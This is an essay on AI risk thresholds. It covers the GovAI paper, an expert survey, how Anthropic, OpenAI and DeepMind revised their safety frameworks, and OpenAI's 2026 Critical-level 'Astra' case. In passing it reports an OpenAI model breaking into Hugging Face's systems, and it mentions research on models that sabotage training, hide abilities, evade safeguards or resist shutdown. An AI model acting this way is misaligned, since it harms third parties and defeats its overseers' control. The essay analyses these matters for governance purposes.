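Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), published the first detailed treatment of risk thresholds for AI in June 2024. They argue mainly that a risk threshold limits harm, which is what the public cares about. Computing power and test scores are only proxies for harm, so a company that relies on them may guard against a harmless ability and miss a dangerous one. Risk thresholds also make different dangers comparable. If a company sets limits on cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, expected deaths, it can spend its safety budget where it saves the most lives. Two capability thresholds might allow very different amounts of risk without anyone noticing.

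They also expect a numerical limit to change how companies behave. A company that has risk estimates but no limit can file the estimates away and carry on, while a limit makes its decisions depend on them. If the company sets the limit in advance, it can't respond to a worrying estimate by deciding that this much risk was acceptable all along. A risk threshold also leaves the choice of safeguards open, so regulators can adopt one without writing today's methods into law.

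The main objection to a numerical limit is that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. Another is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its makers to foresee or answer for. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already handle this problem by limiting which consequences count. A rule could count deaths from an attacker's use of a model but leave out harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. Choosing a number also means deciding how much a life is worth and how much weight future generations deserve, but companies already make such decisions implicitly whenever they release a model.

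The incentive to estimate low is harder to deal with. Once the limit is fixed in advance, a company that can't adjust it has more reason to adjust the estimate. Suppose the limit is one in 1,000 a year and an honest estimate, the product of four uncertain factors, is one in 500. Lowering each factor by 16 percent would bring the estimate just under the limit, and no single change would look unreasonable. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to different assessors, including outsiders, which would make it harder for any of them to aim for a particular total. The company could still choose the assessors, so regulators might have to make their own estimates.

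As a compromise, the paper proposes using a risk threshold mainly to set capability thresholds, as in the power-grid example. The risk threshold would inform decisions without determining them. Exceeding it might oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. The company could also keep a capability threshold that seemed too loose if it had good reason to distrust the risk estimate. This is a sensible way to use poor estimates, but it also leaves the company able to override the limit for bad reasons.

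Experts surveyed since then have been about as cautious. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), respondents gave an average of 1.22 to using risk thresholds to inform release decisions, and exactly 0 to a strict rule against releasing any model above the threshold. Jonas Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 paper, so the survey is not a fully independent check on it.

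### Choosing the number and its scope

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators mostly copy risk limits from other industries. Regulators can also study the risks people accept in daily life or weigh costs against benefits, but few have weighed costs and benefits systematically. Shipping regulators did so by calculating how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, using airline revenue as the measure of benefit, and applying the same ratio to ships. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of scientific discoveries.

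Copying existing limits doesn't give a single answer either. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits in one review ranged from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion a year. Some regulators are especially averse to large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit is one in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people and one in 10 million a year for one that kills 100, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

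A company could also loosen a limit by narrowing its scope. A limit that counted only harm within twelve months would suit business planning, but it would miss deaths from a biological weapon that a terrorist group might need several years to develop with a model's help. The strictness of a limit also depends on the baseline against which risk is measured. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that if companies took account of the risk they expected from competitors' models, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. Within two years, two leading companies had written competitors' behaviour into their policies.

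### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind revised their limits

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. It called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risk acceptable, and many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the policy always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

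The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the language that implied a pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors, mostly keeping its existing safeguards, from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model is now one of the recommendations. Anthropic had also promised to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model could replace an entry-level researcher. It removed that threshold but kept the higher one, which is doubling the pace of AI progress.

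Other changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a category for models that might sabotage the training of their successors and promised risk reports every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. Its board must approve a report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk. It also promised to try to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost.

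Anthropic's main reason was competition. In a passage of the policy quoted by PC Gamer, it warned that if one developer paused alone, those with "the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also acknowledged that it had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a capability threshold, because crossing one could trigger a pause or very expensive safeguards. Koessler and colleagues had predicted much the same problem for numerical estimates.

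Under its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated the risk that remained after safeguards and could release a model only if the rating was "medium" or lower. In April 2025 it dropped the low and medium levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the release of a model with High capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Both rules take safeguards into account, so they might permit many of the same models, but the newer one does not specify how much risk may remain. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would also consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one.

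The same revision widened OpenAI's research to models that hide their abilities, evade safeguards or resist being shut down. Under it, OpenAI also measured help with biological weapons against a fixed baseline of the tools available in 2021. But OpenAI applies its strictest rules only to dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that this leaves out dangers nobody has named or learned to measure.

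Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025, adding material on misaligned AI and a threshold for harmful manipulation. It also began presenting some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both suggested that no company could slow down alone without action by regulators.

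| Company and date | Change | Effect on the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Broader exception when competitors lack equivalent safeguards | Conditional on competitors |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No implied promise to pause | Loosened |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Protection from theft by states becomes an industry recommendation | Conditional on competitors |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Entry-level researcher threshold removed | Redefined and loosened |
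| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular risk reports and a sabotage category | Tightened |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Medium" ceiling replaced by "sufficiently minimize" | Redefined |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Possible release after a competitor's similar model | Conditional on competitors |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Research into concealment, evasion and resistance to shutdown | Broadened |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Harmful manipulation added | Broadened |

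### OpenAI's Critical threshold in August 2026

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The rule's first real test was a model called Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level for cyberattacks. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in some training and said that its largest planned run was still on hold. On 28 August it restarted a large run that it had held back. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

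OpenAI did slow down. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to the company's research and estimates that the new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. It is unclear how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. The pause also followed a separate incident in which another OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A serious breach might have led to a pause even without a framework.

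The timing of OpenAI's announcements also kept the halting rule from applying in full. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and announced at the same time that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI never publicly declared that a model had crossed the threshold while its safeguards were still inadequate. In tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model. Further safeguards were meant to catch the rest. Without a tolerable probability, outsiders cannot tell whether these safeguards were enough.

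OpenAI was already rewriting its framework by then. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI also disputed a report about who was assessing the risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI says the team remains.

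### Learning, or fitting the limit to the plan?

Companies should change their limits as they learn more about the danger. Evidence that a capability is less dangerous than it seemed is a good reason to loosen a threshold, but the expense of a safeguard or a competitor's refusal to adopt it doesn't reduce the danger. Anthropic's reasons for dropping the implied pause were mostly about cost and competition. Some of its other changes look more like responses to what it had learned. For instance, it had promised safeguards for distant levels of capability without clearly defining them, and it replaced those promises with goals for the next few months and years.

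The timing of Anthropic's changes is also evidence of whether a limit would bind. Anthropic removed the entry-level researcher threshold in February, and in November it announced that it had met the higher one. Under the old policy, it would probably have had to explain publicly by then how it had made the risks acceptable. Under the February version, reaching the higher threshold commits it to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which it describes as "no hard commitments". In 1963 Carl Kaysen of Kennedy's staff predicted that the Pentagon would change the rationale for its missile programme without changing the figures. The AI companies have changed both their rationales and their thresholds, but they still plan to build stronger models.

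Competition can still be a legitimate reason to keep going. Suppose four careless companies together create a 4 in 1,000 yearly risk of catastrophe, and a careful fifth company adds 0.5 in 1,000. By continuing, the fifth company makes the public safer only if its research, example and lobbying reduce the risk from the others by more than an eighth. These figures are invented, but Anthropic's argument depends on figures like them, and Anthropic has not published any. If it had a numerical limit, it would have had to make that comparison or openly raise the limit.

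Williams and Freund were at first rather critical of the new policy but came to view it more favourably. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer honesty about this to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value the risk reports, in which Anthropic could declare the industry's overall risk unacceptable while explaining why it was proceeding anyway. That is more honest than playing down the danger, but calling a risk unacceptable would then no longer oblige anyone to stop. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Even if it didn't, the commitment wasn't binding, because the company could withdraw it when it became hard to keep.

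### Alternatives to a number

ALARP requires companies to take precautions unless they cost grossly more than their benefits are worth. The best argument for it is that a company that meets a numerical limit can stop improving, but under ALARP it must keep looking for worthwhile precautions. The company also only has to estimate how much each precaution would help, which can be easier than estimating the whole risk. In the 2024 survey, experts gave an average of 0.90 to using this rule between an upper and a lower risk threshold. Critics find it vague and fear that it stifles innovation. For AI, the hardest question is whether falling behind a competitor counts as a cost, because companies could then reject almost any delay as too expensive.

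Instead of setting a numerical limit, regulators could require every company to use the best safeguards available. An inspector can check whether a company has a particular filter or security system without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. Anthropic's promise to match competitors' safeguards is a voluntary version of this standard, and it could lead companies to compete on safety. But even if every AI developer adopted the strongest known safeguards, the risk could still be intolerable.

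A ban on certain capabilities avoids estimating probabilities. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists agreed on several red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Schuett and colleagues define red lines as applying regardless of a company's safeguards, so Astra would arguably have crossed this one, whereas OpenAI's framework let the company release it with safeguards. A ban is easier to explain and harder to argue around, but it would have kept Astra from people who wanted to find and fix security flaws. Some of the proposed lines need interpretation, such as the one against an AI that would "unduly" increase its own power.

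In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed a different kind of ceiling, which would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on these limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. An agreed ceiling would address the problem of competition if the companies could measure the gap between AI and human capability and check one another's compliance.

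Deliberately vague risk limits have some advantages. A word such as "reasonable" can cover dangers that nobody listed in advance, its meaning can change with the evidence, and it gives companies no exact figure to aim just below. The experts agreed, with an average of 1.20, that companies could distort any threshold by treating it as a target. They agreed less strongly that numbers should be required, with an average of 0.62, and nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed. But vagueness makes people cautious only when someone else will judge them. In deterrence, an attacker who doesn't know what will provoke retaliation has reason to hold back, whereas a developer that interprets "low risk" for itself can choose a convenient meaning. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators very rarely use purely verbal risk thresholds.

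Another option is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". A full safety case would force a developer to set out its reasoning, including the parts that tests can't settle. It can show how a company meets a limit, but it can't replace the limit, because someone still has to decide what counts as "safe enough".

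### Starr's division of labour

McNamara set his criterion himself, and the president and Congress accepted it. Khlaaf and Myers West would instead follow Starr's rule that technologists should only estimate a risk. Starr wanted elected representatives and regulators, guided by public attitudes, to decide whether to accept it. He considered it a sign of an autocratic society when technical experts also made that decision.

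Starr's reasoning was partly about how people value harm. One person disabled for a year loses as many days as 365 people disabled for a day each, but many people would consider the first outcome worse because each further day of disability is harder to bear than the last. Starr thought that autocratic governments and armed forces gave too much weight to the harm to society as a whole, while democracies also considered how it fell on individuals.

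Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of doing both jobs. In their view, these groups use an arms race with China and speculative dangers of extinction to justify weaker standards than safety engineers have traditionally required, especially for military systems. They also argue that lobbying gives the industry far more influence over officials than scientific advisers usually have. If so, moving the decision to a government might not give the public control over it.

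The charge of doing both jobs fits the companies' own frameworks, but it fits some of the safety researchers less well. Koessler and colleagues, for example, call regulators the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds. Governments share the responsibility, since at Seoul they welcomed commitments that let the companies set the thresholds.

Starr's division is also hard to apply strictly. An analyst who reports only expected deaths, or counts only the risk that a model adds to existing ones, has already chosen a way of valuing harm. Starr, an engineer, himself recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of one death a year per 10,000 people, on the grounds that people accept similar risks in ordinary life. A more workable rule would let experts recommend a limit as long as they explained the value judgements behind it and somebody accountable to the public could reject it.

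### Acting before governments do

The usual reply to Khlaaf and Myers West is that companies are already deciding how much risk to impose, so refusing to set a limit would only hide the decision. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds now, although they would prefer regulators to set them. In September 2026, OpenAI said that it had strengthened its own safeguards and warned that policymakers had a "closing window" to establish lasting ones.

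This is a good reason for companies to set temporary limits, but it doesn't give them the final say. A company that sets a stricter limit than the public would want mainly harms its own business and customers, while a laxer limit puts everyone else at risk. So the need to act early justifies extra caution much better than it justifies accepting extra risk on the public's behalf.

AI companies and their employees have increasingly asked governments to intervene. In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic had said that the ability to slow down would probably be a good thing, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for pacing AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's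 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In March, Williams and Freund had argued that if competition prevented Anthropic from pausing, the company should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's proposals for federal legislation in June and November partly answered them.

### What the experts preferred

Schuett and colleagues asked directly who should set thresholds. The averages below use the same scale from −2 to 2:

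| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The experts rejected the idea that companies should set the limits until governments are ready, which is roughly the present arrangement. They also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest could influence the process (1.54) and that companies might play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). But they agreed with Starr only in part. They gave more support to consulting AI companies (1.12) than to consulting the public (0.66), and were neutral about basing limits on the risks people accept in everyday life. Some doubted that the public had enough technical knowledge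 to contribute much. A lack of technical knowledge would be a good reason not to ask the public to estimate a risk, but a weaker reason not to ask how much risk it would accept.

Only 116 people completed the survey. Most of those invited belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the others were AI researchers. Nearly half of the respondents who gave a location lived in the United States or Britain. About 25 respondents worked in the private sector, and they were neutral on whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, while the other experts leaned in favour. The survey took place before the companies made their limits conditional on competitors in 2025 and 2026, and its questions did not cover whether thresholds were a good idea.

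Panels are popular because they let everyone take part, but a panel also needs a rule for resolving disagreements and someone with the power to enforce its decision. McNamara could hold the Air Force to about a thousand Minuteman missiles because he controlled the budget request. If a panel could only publish its preferred limit, AI developers would be free to choose another.
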